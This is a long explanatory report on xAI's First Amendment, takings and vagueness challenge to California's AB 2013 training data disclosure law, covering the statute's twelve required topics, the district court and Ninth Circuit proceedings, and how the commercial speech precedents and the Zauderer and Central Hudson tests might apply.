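# Can mandatory training data disclosure survive constitutional and trade secret challenges?

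## What do training data disclosure laws require, and what is xAI's lawsuit about?

Training data disclosure laws require companies that build AI systems to publish a description of the material those systems learned from. The leading American example is California's Assembly Bill 2013, or AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces text, images, video or sound, to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The European Union imposes a similar duty. Three days before the California law took effect, xAI, the company Elon Musk founded that makes the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to strike it down. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that backs the law, describes the case in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) as one of the first major federal tests of a state's power to require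 such disclosure. xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI, but the court papers keep the old name.

### How a model learns from data that outsiders cannot see

A generative model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts until they capture the patterns in a mass of examples. Its training data are the examples used at every stage of its development. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes how engineers prepare this data. They collect datasets from the public internet, buy or license others, and compile some themselves. They then remove duplicates and incomplete entries and convert the material into tokens, which are numerical units that stand for words, characters or phrases.

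In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model works through this material predicting each next token, and the computer adjusts the model's numbers to improve the predictions. xAI says this takes thousands of processors, weeks of computing and millions of dollars. The resulting model can continue a piece of text but answers questions erratically. Developers address this in post-training by showing the model chosen examples of good answers, having people or other models rate its output, and setting it practice tasks with a reward for success. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected dataset. People choose and label this later data more carefully than anyone could for the much larger pre-training dataset.

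Some training data is synthetic, meaning that a machine generated it. A developer might have one model write thousands of worked solutions to mathematics problems and then train another model on them. The California statute defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that share some of the seed data's statistical characteristics.

Users see none of this, because the finished product only gives them answers. Even someone who downloads a model gets no list of the documents used to train it. The public therefore learns about this data mostly from what developers choose to disclose. Ben Rashkovich told Transformer, in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, that the public "knows almost nothing" about training data. Rashkovich is a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which has filed a brief against xAI.

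Companies have a commercial reason to keep their training data secret. xAI uses the example of two developers who each build a model for legal work. Both will probably collect opinions from court websites. One also finds a less obvious source, or assembles a private collection of briefs, and its model does better on legal questions. If the rival learns where that extra material came from, it can get the same material. xAI told the court that its employees sign confidentiality terms, that it stores datasets in places known only to staff who need them, and that access to a dataset expires when a project no longer requires it.

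### What AB 2013 requires

The bill was introduced on 31 January 2024 and became law on 28 September 2024, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. The introduced version, in LegiScan's *CA AB2013*, covered all AI systems, but the legislature narrowed the bill to generative ones. The law is two short sections of the California Civil Code, with the definitions in section 3110 and the disclosure duty in section 3111.

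The duty to provide a summary applies to "developers", which *Civil Code section 3110* on Public.Law defines as any person, partnership, corporation, or state or local agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies an AI system for use by members of the public. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model enough to materially change what it does, and offers the result to Californians, is also a developer. The duty applies whatever the developer's size and whether or not users pay.

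Section 3111, which Counsel Stack's *California § 3111* reproduces in full, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop the system. The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose;
3. how many data points they contain, for which general ranges will do, with estimates for datasets that keep changing;
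4. what types of data points these are, meaning the kinds of label in a labelled dataset and the general characteristics of an unlabelled one;
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone;
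9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose;
10. the period over which someone collected the data, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates on which the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether the system's development used, or still uses, synthetic data.

These topics differ in how much detail they require. Half begin with "whether", and a developer could answer most of those in a sentence. Two more require dates. The first four require actual description, and xAI attacks those and the question about purchase and licensing most directly. It objects to the items on intellectual property and personal information only if California wants more than a yes or no. The summary must include these topics but is "not limited to" them, a phrase that has caused California some trouble in court.

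The law also covers post-training. Section 3110 defines "train" to include testing, validating and fine-tuning a system, so a developer must also describe the smaller, more carefully chosen datasets it used after pre-training.

The law also covers systems and substantial modifications released on or after 1 January 2022, though the first summaries were not due until 1 January 2026. xAI began building models in the spring of 2023 and released the first Grok that November, so every Grok is covered, including versions that few people still use. Perkins Coie, a law firm, pointed out that developers might have to reconstruct records of datasets they had assembled years earlier without expecting such a requirement. After the first deadline, developers must provide a new summary before each new release or substantial modification.

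AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is to help ensure security and integrity (in practice, mostly cybersecurity), systems whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes that only a federal entity can use. It has no exemption for trade secrets. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bahrad Sokhansanj contrasts this with California's SB 53, a separate law on the safety practices of the most advanced developers, which lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

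AB 2013 also has no penalty of its own. According to Perkins Coie, enforcement was expected, in the analysis prepared for an Assembly committee, to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the Attorney General sue a business for practices that break some other law. The state's Justice Department asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law fund to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. As of January 2026, according to Sokhansanj, the Attorney General had brought no case and had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary needs to be. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without suing.

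AB 2013 contains no statement of purpose, so the two sides argue about its aims from the legislative record. A Senate floor analysis of August 2024, which xAI quotes, presents the bill as a way to give consumers documentation about training data and to help "identify and mitigate biases". The legislature also spoke of letting Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The Senate analysis also includes a description of data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but that came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill. The purpose matters in court because the summary looks like an ordinary product disclosure if it is meant to inform buyers, while an aim of removing bias gives xAI some room to argue that California wants to influence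 its models' output.

### The case so far

xAI filed its complaint on 29 December 2025 in the federal district court for the Central District of California. The defendant is Rob Bonta, the state's Attorney General. xAI wants the court to declare the law unconstitutional and to bar its enforcement permanently, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains, and it makes three claims:

- **Speech.** The First Amendment forbids California to make the company publish facts about its models that it would rather keep to itself.
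- **Property.** The sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, and forcing it to publish them is a taking of property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires.
- **Vagueness.** Terms such as "dataset" and "high-level summary" are so unclear that a developer cannot know what it must publish, which violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process.

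The next day, xAI posted a short disclosure of its own, telling the court that it was a precaution and revealed no trade secrets. The disclosure affected whether xAI had standing to sue in federal court, which requires an actual or imminent injury. California argued that xAI lacked standing because no one had tried to enforce the law against it. After a hearing on 23 February 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal ordered the state to file a further response. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) describes a filing in which xAI complained that the state still had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law. Bernal sided with xAI on standing. He thought the threat of enforcement was credible enough because xAI had disclosed only a little and plainly meant to disclose no more, while the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

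That was the only point xAI won. It asked on 16 January for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement while the case continued. Judge Bernal refused on 4 March (some reports say 5 March). He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally, and that the statute is probably clear enough.

xAI appealed on 17 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, and Judge Bernal paused the proceedings before him. In its opening brief in May, xAI called his ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the summaries help consumers choose between products, which makes them "classic commercial speech", in the words that MLex quoted in *California AG defends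 data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Outside groups then filed briefs on the state's side, among them CAIDP, the Knight First Amendment Institute and LASST, the last together with 28 scholars and civil society groups. Meanwhile xAI had opened a second front. In April it sued Colorado over that state's AI Act, also on constitutional grounds, as Simpson (2026) notes in *xAI v. Bonta*.

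Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard argument on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report relayed by Popular AI. The question is hard for California because almost any fact about how a company makes a product might interest some buyer, and the law's list of topics, which is expressly "not limited to" its twelve entries, doesn't suggest an obvious stopping point. A court that wants to uphold the law will have to find a limit, perhaps in the words "high-level". By 28 November the panel had published no decision, and the disclosure requirement remained in force.

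### How hard a test the law must pass

Much of the dispute over the speech claim is about how closely judges should examine the law. American courts have three levels of review for such cases.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test, and few laws pass it. The state must show that its law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for commercial speech and comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case about an electric utility's advertising. Under this test, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. It applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and it requires only a reasonable connection between the disclosure and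 the state's aim. Lawyers often call this a form of rational basis review.

The choice of standard could easily decide the outcome for AB 2013. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why a less intrusive measure, such as a confidential report to a regulator or published tests of model performance, wouldn't be enough. Under intermediate scrutiny, it would need to show that the summaries help consumers and that the twelve topics do not go much beyond what that purpose requires. Under *Zauderer*, a sensible account of why buyers might care about training data would probably be enough, provided the burden on developers is modest.

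xAI asks for strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal applied the intermediate test. California and LASST want the Ninth Circuit to use the lenient one, and the stakes extend well beyond training data. If the court applies strict scrutiny and finds that AB 2013 fails it, Transformer warns, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, and a broad ruling could reach the transparency provisions that California, New York and Illinois have enacted for advanced AI. Rashkovich, an advocate in the case, calls transparency "the floor for AI governance" and sees the case as a test of whether the First Amendment can be used to remove it. The panel need not rule so broadly. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group on California's side, thinks xAI's chances are "probably pretty low". Still, even the intermediate test would give companies firmer ground for suing than the lenient one.

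These levels apply only to the speech claim. The property and vagueness claims have their own tests, so xAI could lose on speech and still win on either of them.

### Why the March ruling did not settle the case

In a facial challenge, a party asks the court to hold a law invalid for everyone. The party must usually show that the law is unconstitutional in all of its applications or, in speech cases, that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the legitimate ones. In an as-applied challenge, the party asks the court to hold the law unconstitutional only in the party's own circumstances. This is easier to win, but a victory frees only the company that sued. Other developers could then rely on the court's reasoning.

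xAI's motion presented the speech and property claims as applied to the company, and the vagueness claim both ways. Judge Bernal treated the whole challenge as an as-applied one, as the extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* show, and this cost xAI some of its arguments. The company had asked, for instance, whether a developer must publish summaries for systems it merely licenses from others. That may be a good question, but xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems, so the judge declined to answer it. The approach also meant that xAI had to talk about its own datasets. Its filings said a good deal about how AI companies in general gain an advantage from their data and rather little about what was special in xAI's.

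The March ruling is also limited because xAI had asked for a preliminary injunction. To get one, a party must show that it is likely to win in the end, that it faces irreparable harm in the meantime, that this harm outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the order would serve the public interest. Judge Bernal considered only the first requirement. On the speech claim, he found a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win. He indicated that he might change his mind if xAI showed that high-level summaries are of little use for important consumer decisions, or that California demands more than transparency requires. The law firm Jones Walker writes in *When courts become the regulator* that the court "was not blessing the law's constitutionality".

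xAI's answer on appeal is that the judge put the burden in the wrong place. It says he accepted that mere "consumer curiosity" cannot justify the law, and then ruled for California on speculation that the state might one day prove something better, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). There is something to this. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) the Supreme Court held that the burdens of proof at this early stage follow the burdens at trial, and under intermediate scrutiny it is the state that must justify its law. A thin record may therefore hurt California more than Judge Bernal allowed. On the property claim it hurts xAI, which has to identify its own secrets.

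If the Ninth Circuit affirms, the case goes back to Judge Bernal, the two sides gather evidence, and xAI can still win at summary judgment or trial. If it reverses, xAI may get the temporary order it seeks, but California can still win later. The panel could also rule on which constitutional test applies to AB 2013. Judge Bernal would then have to use that test for the rest of the case, as would every other federal trial judge in the circuit who faces a similar law.

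## Is a training data summary commercial speech?

Before the judges can choose among the three tests, they have to decide what kind of speech a training data summary is. The Supreme Court normally applies strict scrutiny to laws that order people to say something in particular, because such laws dictate the content of their speech. This protection covers companies as well as individuals, and it extends to facts that a speaker would rather not mention. Commercial speech is the main exception. If the summaries are commercial speech, California will probably face intermediate scrutiny or the lenient *Zauderer* test. Otherwise, it will face strict scrutiny and will probably lose.

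The three Ninth Circuit decisions since 2024 that bear most closely on AB 2013 support that forecast. Every requirement that the judges classified as commercial speech survived, and every requirement they classified as noncommercial failed.

### A narrow definition and a wider one

On the narrow definition, commercial speech "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", as an advertisement offering shoes at a certain price does. The Supreme Court used this phrase in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), in which a contraceptive maker wanted to mail unsolicited leaflets to the public. Some of the leaflets did more than propose a sale, because they mostly discussed venereal disease and how to prevent it. The Court still treated them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, they mentioned the company's products, and the company had an economic reason to send them. It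 added that none of these features would have been enough alone, and that it was not requiring all three in every case.

In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court sided with a mushroom grower that objected to paying for advertisements promoting mushrooms in general. In passing, the Court repeated the narrow definition but qualified it with the word "usually". xAI left that word out when it quoted the case in its opening brief to the Ninth Circuit, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) pointed out in a brief supporting California. The omission matters because xAI's argument works only if the definition always holds.

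Training data summaries do not fit the narrow definition of commercial speech, because a list of datasets is not an offer to sell a chatbot. xAI also has no economic motive to publish one, since it would rather publish nothing.

For disclosures that a government compels, the Ninth Circuit uses a wider definition of commercial speech. It also counts speech as commercial if it tells people about the terms of an actual or potential transaction, even where the older tests fit badly. The court reasons that those tests were developed for advertising, where a company chooses to speak. A company that files a report because the law requires it has no commercial motive for filing, so insisting on such a motive would exclude many mandatory disclosures. Judges who apply the wider definition are meant to draw "common-sense distinctions" from the facts of each case. This leaves much undecided, and the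 court has had to work out the limits one law at a time.

### X Corp.: reports on content moderation

X Corp. sued over California's AB 587, which required large platforms to report to the state on how they moderated content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and concluded that the requirement was probably unconstitutional.

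The judges accepted that a platform's existing terms of service might be commercial speech, since a user needs them to know what the platform offers. But AB 587 also required a company to restate its practices in categories the state had chosen, and so to take an implicit position on whether a platform should police those categories at all. A platform whose rules never mentioned hate speech would have had to report that fact using the state's categories. The court described a company's opinions about its policies, and its reasons for them, as "different in character and kind" from the policies themselves.

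AB 2013 contains no list of contested categories, and a developer describes its datasets in its own words. But the law does require some reasons. The developer must explain how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and what it meant to achieve by cleaning or modifying them. xAI relies on both requirements when it compares its case to X Corp.'s.

### Stolfi: reports on drug prices

A 2018 Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report their prices to a state agency and explain how they set them. The agency publishes the reports, subject to trade secret protection. The manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA, challenged the law on its face and won in the trial court. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh, reversed that decision.

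She gave two separate grounds on the speech claim, according to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*. One concerned reports to government. PhRMA wanted strict scrutiny for all such reports unless they were commercial speech. Oregon wanted it only for reports that force a company to make a political or ideological statement, and the court agreed with Oregon. Under that approach, a judge doesn't have to decide whether a report is commercial speech.

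On the other ground, the court assumed that PhRMA was right about the approach and still ruled for Oregon. It held that the reports were commercial speech because they gave buyers "product-specific economic information" about drugs on the market and had no expressive meaning of their own. The court also called the requirement "closely tethered to the sale of a product" (quoted in Mondaq's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261*). The requirement passed intermediate scrutiny because Oregon had a substantial interest in reducing the gap between what manufacturers know and what buyers know.

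California can use only this second ground. Summaries under AB 2013 go straight to the public, and xAI told the Ninth Circuit that this distinguishes its case from one about reports to an agency. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology answered that Oregon's agency publishes the reports anyway. xAI seems to be right that the special rule for government reports doesn't cover AB 2013. But Judge Bernal relied on the commercial speech ground, under which it matters little whether buyers get the information from the company or from an agency. In the Ninth Circuit, an alternative holding like this one binds later panels.

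Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He objected to the explanations of pricing, which he thought made manufacturers recast their pricing strategies "in language prescribed by Oregon". This objection resembles the reasoning in *X Corp.* He also thought the majority's definition had "no clear limiting principle", because almost any fact about a product could help somebody decide whether to buy it.

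His point about explanations has some force. A manufacturer that reports a price increase of 12 per cent is stating a fact, but when it explains why the increase was necessary, it is also defending itself in a political argument about the cost of medicine. The majority still considered the reports commercial speech, and it took the same view of information about a company's internal decisions. That helps California, which requires explanations on a much less contentious subject.

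### Sanchez: reports on emissions and climate risk

The newest of the three decisions, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, came nine days before the argument in xAI's appeal and concerns two California climate laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675. Business groups asked for a preliminary injunction against both laws, and the trial judge refused. On 9 November 2026 a divided panel reversed part of that decision.

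SB 253 sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 emissions come from sources that the company owns or controls, and Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys. Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of its value chain, meaning its suppliers, contractors and the people who use its products.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that reports on Scopes 1 and 2 are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and bear on investment decisions. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the *Zauderer* test applied, and found that California's reporting requirement probably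 satisfied intermediate scrutiny. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the judges credited studies in which emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 per cent under similar mandatory reporting.

Scope 3 reports fared worse. The majority wrote that they "concern diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", and so are too weakly connected to the company's own operations and to investors' transactions to be commercial speech. Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and the requirement probably failed it. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that accuracy was part of the problem, because a company would have to gather figures from its suppliers or fall back on industry averages. The majority did not think either method was accurate enough to justify the requirement, when California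 could have encouraged voluntary reporting or produced estimates itself.

SB 261's climate-risk reporting requirement failed for a different reason. A company has to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should influence its strategy. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" and again applied strict scrutiny. Judge Mark Bennett concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part.

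*Sanchez*, like the March ruling on AB 2013, decides only who is likely to win. The trial judge must now decide whether he can cut the Scope 3 requirement out of SB 253 and leave the rest in force. If he can't, the whole law may fall. WilmerHale expected further review and put the deadline for asking the full court to rehear the case at about 23 November. In the meantime, *Sanchez* and *Stolfi* bind the three judges hearing xAI's appeal, who can distinguish the two decisions but cannot overrule them.

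### xAI's arguments and the replies

xAI set out its objections to the wider definition most fully in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed at the Supreme Court in support of PhRMA. It argued there that the Ninth Circuit had made a "category error". When a company advertises, the state may restrict what it says or make it add a fact that keeps the advertisement from misleading people. When the company says nothing, there is no commercial speech for the state to regulate, and the state is simply compelling speech. xAI made a related point in its Ninth Circuit brief, that it has no economic motive to publish a summary.

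Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology replied that food producers have no economic motive to report saturated fat, and drug makers have none to report dangerous interactions. Judge Koh had likewise observed in *Stolfi* that courts routinely treat product disclosures as commercial speech even when the company would lose money by making them.

This reply answers the point about motive but doesn't fully answer the point about silence. The figure for saturated fat appears on a package that already offers the food for sale, so a court can see it as an addition to a message the producer chose to send, whereas a training data summary stands alone on a web page. But a company that promotes a chatbot to the public is already speaking about it, and it would be strange if the Constitution gave the company more protection because the summary was one click away from the sales page.

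xAI's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that the wider definition has no limit. Shoppers would like to know how Rolex decides who may buy a Daytona watch, whether Apple's suppliers obey labour laws, and how many hours a junior banker at Goldman Sachs works. If a fact becomes commercial speech because it might affect somebody's purchase, a state could demand all of this. xAI adds that the reasoning is circular, because a fact's usefulness to buyers both makes the disclosure commercial speech, so that the law faces an easier test, and supplies the state interest that satisfies that test.

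Judge Forrest's question at the November argument raised the same difficulty, and California can now use *Sanchez* to answer part of it. Working conditions at Apple's suppliers resemble Scope 3 emissions because both concern what other companies do. xAI also imagines a law requiring a car manufacturer to say whether a competitor's vehicle is better than its own, which is a matter of opinion. A court that followed *Sanchez* could hold that neither disclosure is commercial speech.

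The Rolex and Goldman examples are harder to dismiss because they concern a company's own conduct. A court could say that a banker's hours have too little to do with the service a client buys, but it would be drawing that line from common sense, not from a rule. Training data falls well inside any such line because it goes into the product and helps determine what the product can do. That connection is closer than the one between a company's emissions and the return on its shares.

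The dispute over reasons comes from *X Corp.* Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told the court that developers' reasons for cleaning data and their intentions for their systems are not controversial. That is true of most cleaning, such as removing duplicate pages, but less true when a developer filters out text it considers hateful, false or politically slanted.

xAI has another way to reach strict scrutiny, one that doesn't depend on the definition of commercial speech. According to Transformer, it argues that California is discriminating against it because of its viewpoints. Judge Bernal found nothing in the statute to suggest that the state wants to influence what models say, as the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy show. He acknowledged that some people would use the summaries to avoid models that they thought politically biased, but he considered that a choice consumers are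 entitled to make.

He relied mainly on *Stolfi* and the earlier cases, which he read as treating a compelled disclosure as commercial speech if it gives people information about a transaction they are making or might make. He thought a training data summary does this because it helps people decide which model to use or whether to rely on its output. His example was a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data before trusting it on such questions. California made the same argument on appeal.

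The state's supporters compare the summary to a list of ingredients. xAI resists the comparison in its speech claim, but according to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, xAI's lawyer used it at the February hearing to argue that the company's training data is a trade secret. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because a recipe can be secret and still matter to the person eating the food, but they make it awkward for xAI to claim that training data has nothing to do with the product.

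These arguments reflect a disagreement about why the First Amendment protects commercial speech. If it does so to serve the public's interest in accurate information about products, courts have little reason to be suspicious of a law that produces more of that information. The legal scholar Robert Post has defended this view, and the Supreme Court has often explained the doctrine in similar terms. xAI starts instead from the company's freedom to decide what to say, including whether to speak. It points out that a law forbidding drug makers to explain their prices would probably face strict scrutiny, and asks why a law compelling them to explain should face less. Under the public-interest view, the two laws differ because a ban keeps information from the public while a disclosure law supplies it. The Ninth Circuit's decisions mostly follow the public-interest view, but *X Corp.* and the second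 half of *Sanchez* show that the court fully protects the company's freedom when the state asks for opinions.

### The twelve topics after Sanchez

No court has yet applied *Sanchez* to AB 2013, so the sorting below is an inference from that decision, not settled law. It covers only the speech claim and uses the statute's own numbering.

| Topic | Nearest match in *Sanchez* | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
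| Number of data points (3) | Company's own operations | Low |
| Types of data points (4) | Company's own operations | Low |
| Purchase or licensing (6) | Company's own operations | Low |
| Personal information (7) and aggregate consumer information (8) | Company's own product | Low |
| Whether the developer modified the data (9, first part) | Company's own operations | Low |
| Dates of first use (11) | Company's own operations | Low |
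| Use of synthetic data (12) | Company's own operations | Low |
| Period of collection (10) | Own operations, unless someone else collected the data | Low to moderate |
| Sources or owners (1) | Own operations for sources, third parties for owners | Moderate |
| Copyright, trademark and patent (5) | Third parties | Moderate |
| How the datasets further the system's purpose (2) | Explanation | Moderate to high |
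| Purpose of modifying the data (9, second part) | Explanation | Highest |

The dates of first use and the question about synthetic data look safest from a speech challenge, because the developer can answer from what it knows about how it built its product, without making a judgement. The number and types of data points are nearly as safe, although they require more work. xAI's real complaint about these two topics, and about purchase and licensing, is that rivals could use the answers, which belongs under its property claim. The *Stolfi* majority made no exception for sensitive business information when it defined commercial speech, so a topic can be safe from a speech challenge and still be vulnerable to a trade secret claim.

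The topics about third parties are more open to challenge, since a developer may not know who owns the material it collected. A post on an internet forum might belong to the forum, to the person who posted it, or to a newspaper that person copied. If California expected a developer to trace this ownership, the developer would have to rely on guesswork, as companies do in Scope 3 reporting.

The statute doesn't seem to require that much. Its wording is "sources *or* owners", so a developer could arguably just name where it got the data, which is a fact about its own conduct. On intellectual property, it requires the developer to disclose only whether the datasets include protected material. Copyright arises automatically when someone writes something original, so a developer that trained on a large sample of the web can say yes without checking individual pages. Training data disclosure also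 differs in kind from Scope 3 disclosure, because a developer has held copies of its training data and built its product from them, whereas a company never handles the emissions its suppliers produce.

The explanations of purpose are the hardest items on the list to defend as commercial speech. The *Stolfi* majority accepted explanations of drug prices, but *X Corp.* and the ruling on SB 261 both went against laws that required companies to give reasons or make judgements. Most answers are still defensible because their subject is uncontroversial. For example, a developer can say that it included computer code so that the model would learn to program, which nobody will read as a political position.

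Requiring developers to disclose why they modified the data is riskier. If a developer removed websites that it regards as racist or as sources of disinformation, explaining why would resemble the content moderation reports in *X Corp.*, but for training data instead of user posts. California could reduce the risk by accepting a general answer, such as "to remove harmful material". It also helps that the developer, not the state, chooses the words. But the requirements most likely to fail on speech grounds include some that would give outsiders the information they most want.

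If a court struck down one of these topics, it would have to decide whether the others could remain in force without it, as the trial judge must now do with SB 253. Separating the topics would be fairly easy as a matter of drafting, because each makes sense alone. The phrase "not limited to" is more of a problem, and a court might well read it narrowly so that the state could not later demand further reasons or third-party facts.

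The classification is also less certain for developers who aren't in business. AB 2013 applies to a university group that releases a free model as much as to xAI, but a research group with nothing to sell would have a better argument that its summary is not commercial speech. That argument could still fail, because a free product can compete in a market, and Judge Bernal spoke of people who use or rely on a model, not only of people who pay.

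### The Supreme Court petition

All of this could change if the Supreme Court takes up *Stolfi*. PhRMA petitioned for review in February 2026, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day* (No. 25-1018) after the Oregon official who enforces the law. xAI filed a supporting brief on 26 March, nine days after it appealed the AB 2013 ruling. The company told the justices that Judge Bernal had felt bound by *Stolfi* and that his decision showed how far other states could now go. In June the Court asked for the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it. The justices normally wait for the Solicitor General's brief before they decide whether to hear a case.

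If they decline, *Stolfi* remains the law in the Ninth Circuit. If they take the case and adopt the narrow definition, AB 2013 loses its main support on the speech claim, and so does the part of *Sanchez* that upheld emissions reports.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argued that California could still rely on two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2019. *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* upheld a requirement that mobile phone shops give customers a notice about radiation exposure, and *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* concerned warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. These decisions are only a partial substitute because in both cases the government attached its message to a sale or an advertisement, and xAI argues that AB 2013 attaches its disclosure to neither.

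The Court could also agree with Judge Bea about explanations and otherwise keep the wider definition. California would then have trouble defending the two explanations of purpose, but it could still defend the counts, dates and types of data as facts about a product.

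## Which constitutional test applies, and would the law pass it?

If a training data summary is commercial speech, either *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* applies. The two tests differ mostly in the evidence they require, and so far neither side has produced much evidence on whether the summaries help buyers.

### How the two tests work

Philip Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer who advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him partly for this omission, and the Supreme Court upheld the discipline on that ground. It reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information it carries is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding facts from them.

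Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) sets out how courts in the Ninth Circuit now apply the test:

1. The disclosure must be purely factual. It has to be literally true, and even a true statement fails if it would mislead people.
2. It must be uncontroversial, so the state can't make a company take sides in a heated political or scientific dispute.
3. It must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest. In this setting, "substantial" means little more than "not trivial".
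4. It must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The burden that counts is one that discourages a company from speaking, such as a warning so large that it crowds out the advertisement.

If a disclosure requirement fails either of the first two points, courts apply the *Central Hudson* test instead. If it fails the third or fourth, it is unconstitutional.

*Central Hudson* concerned a New York ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use more electricity. Under its test, a court first asks whether the speech concerns lawful activity and is not misleading, because otherwise the Constitution doesn't protect it. The court then applies intermediate scrutiny, asking in turn whether the government has a substantial interest, whether the law directly advances that interest, and whether it regulates no more than necessary.

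New York's ban failed at the last step because it also stopped the utility from promoting efficient equipment. The Court suggested that the state might instead have required the advertisements to include information about efficiency and cost.

Later cases tightened the test in some ways and loosened it in another. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a state needs more than "speculation or conjecture" to show that a harm is real and that its law will reduce it to a material degree. The Court also refused to consider any interest the state had not put forward itself. But under *Board of Trustees v. Fox* (1989), the state needs only a reasonable fit between its law and its goal, not the least restrictive law possible.

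### Does *Zauderer* apply only to misleading advertising?

xAI says that it does. A state may ban misleading advertising outright, xAI argued to the Supreme Court, so ordering an advertiser to add a correction is just a milder use of the same power. It has no such power over truthful advertising.

California's supporters rely on the other half of the *Zauderer* opinion. If an advertiser has little interest in withholding facts, that remains true even if its advertisement would mislead no one. The Court also upheld Ohio's disclosure rule but struck down its restrictions on what Zauderer could put in his advertisements, and said the two kinds of law were materially different. This fits the position of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology that *Central Hudson* applies to restrictions and *Zauderer* to disclosures.

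The Supreme Court has not squarely settled the question. *Milavetz v. United States* (2010) concerned a federal law that required certain businesses to say in their advertisements that they helped people file for bankruptcy. The Court upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but it stressed that promising debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy was inherently misleading, which helps xAI.

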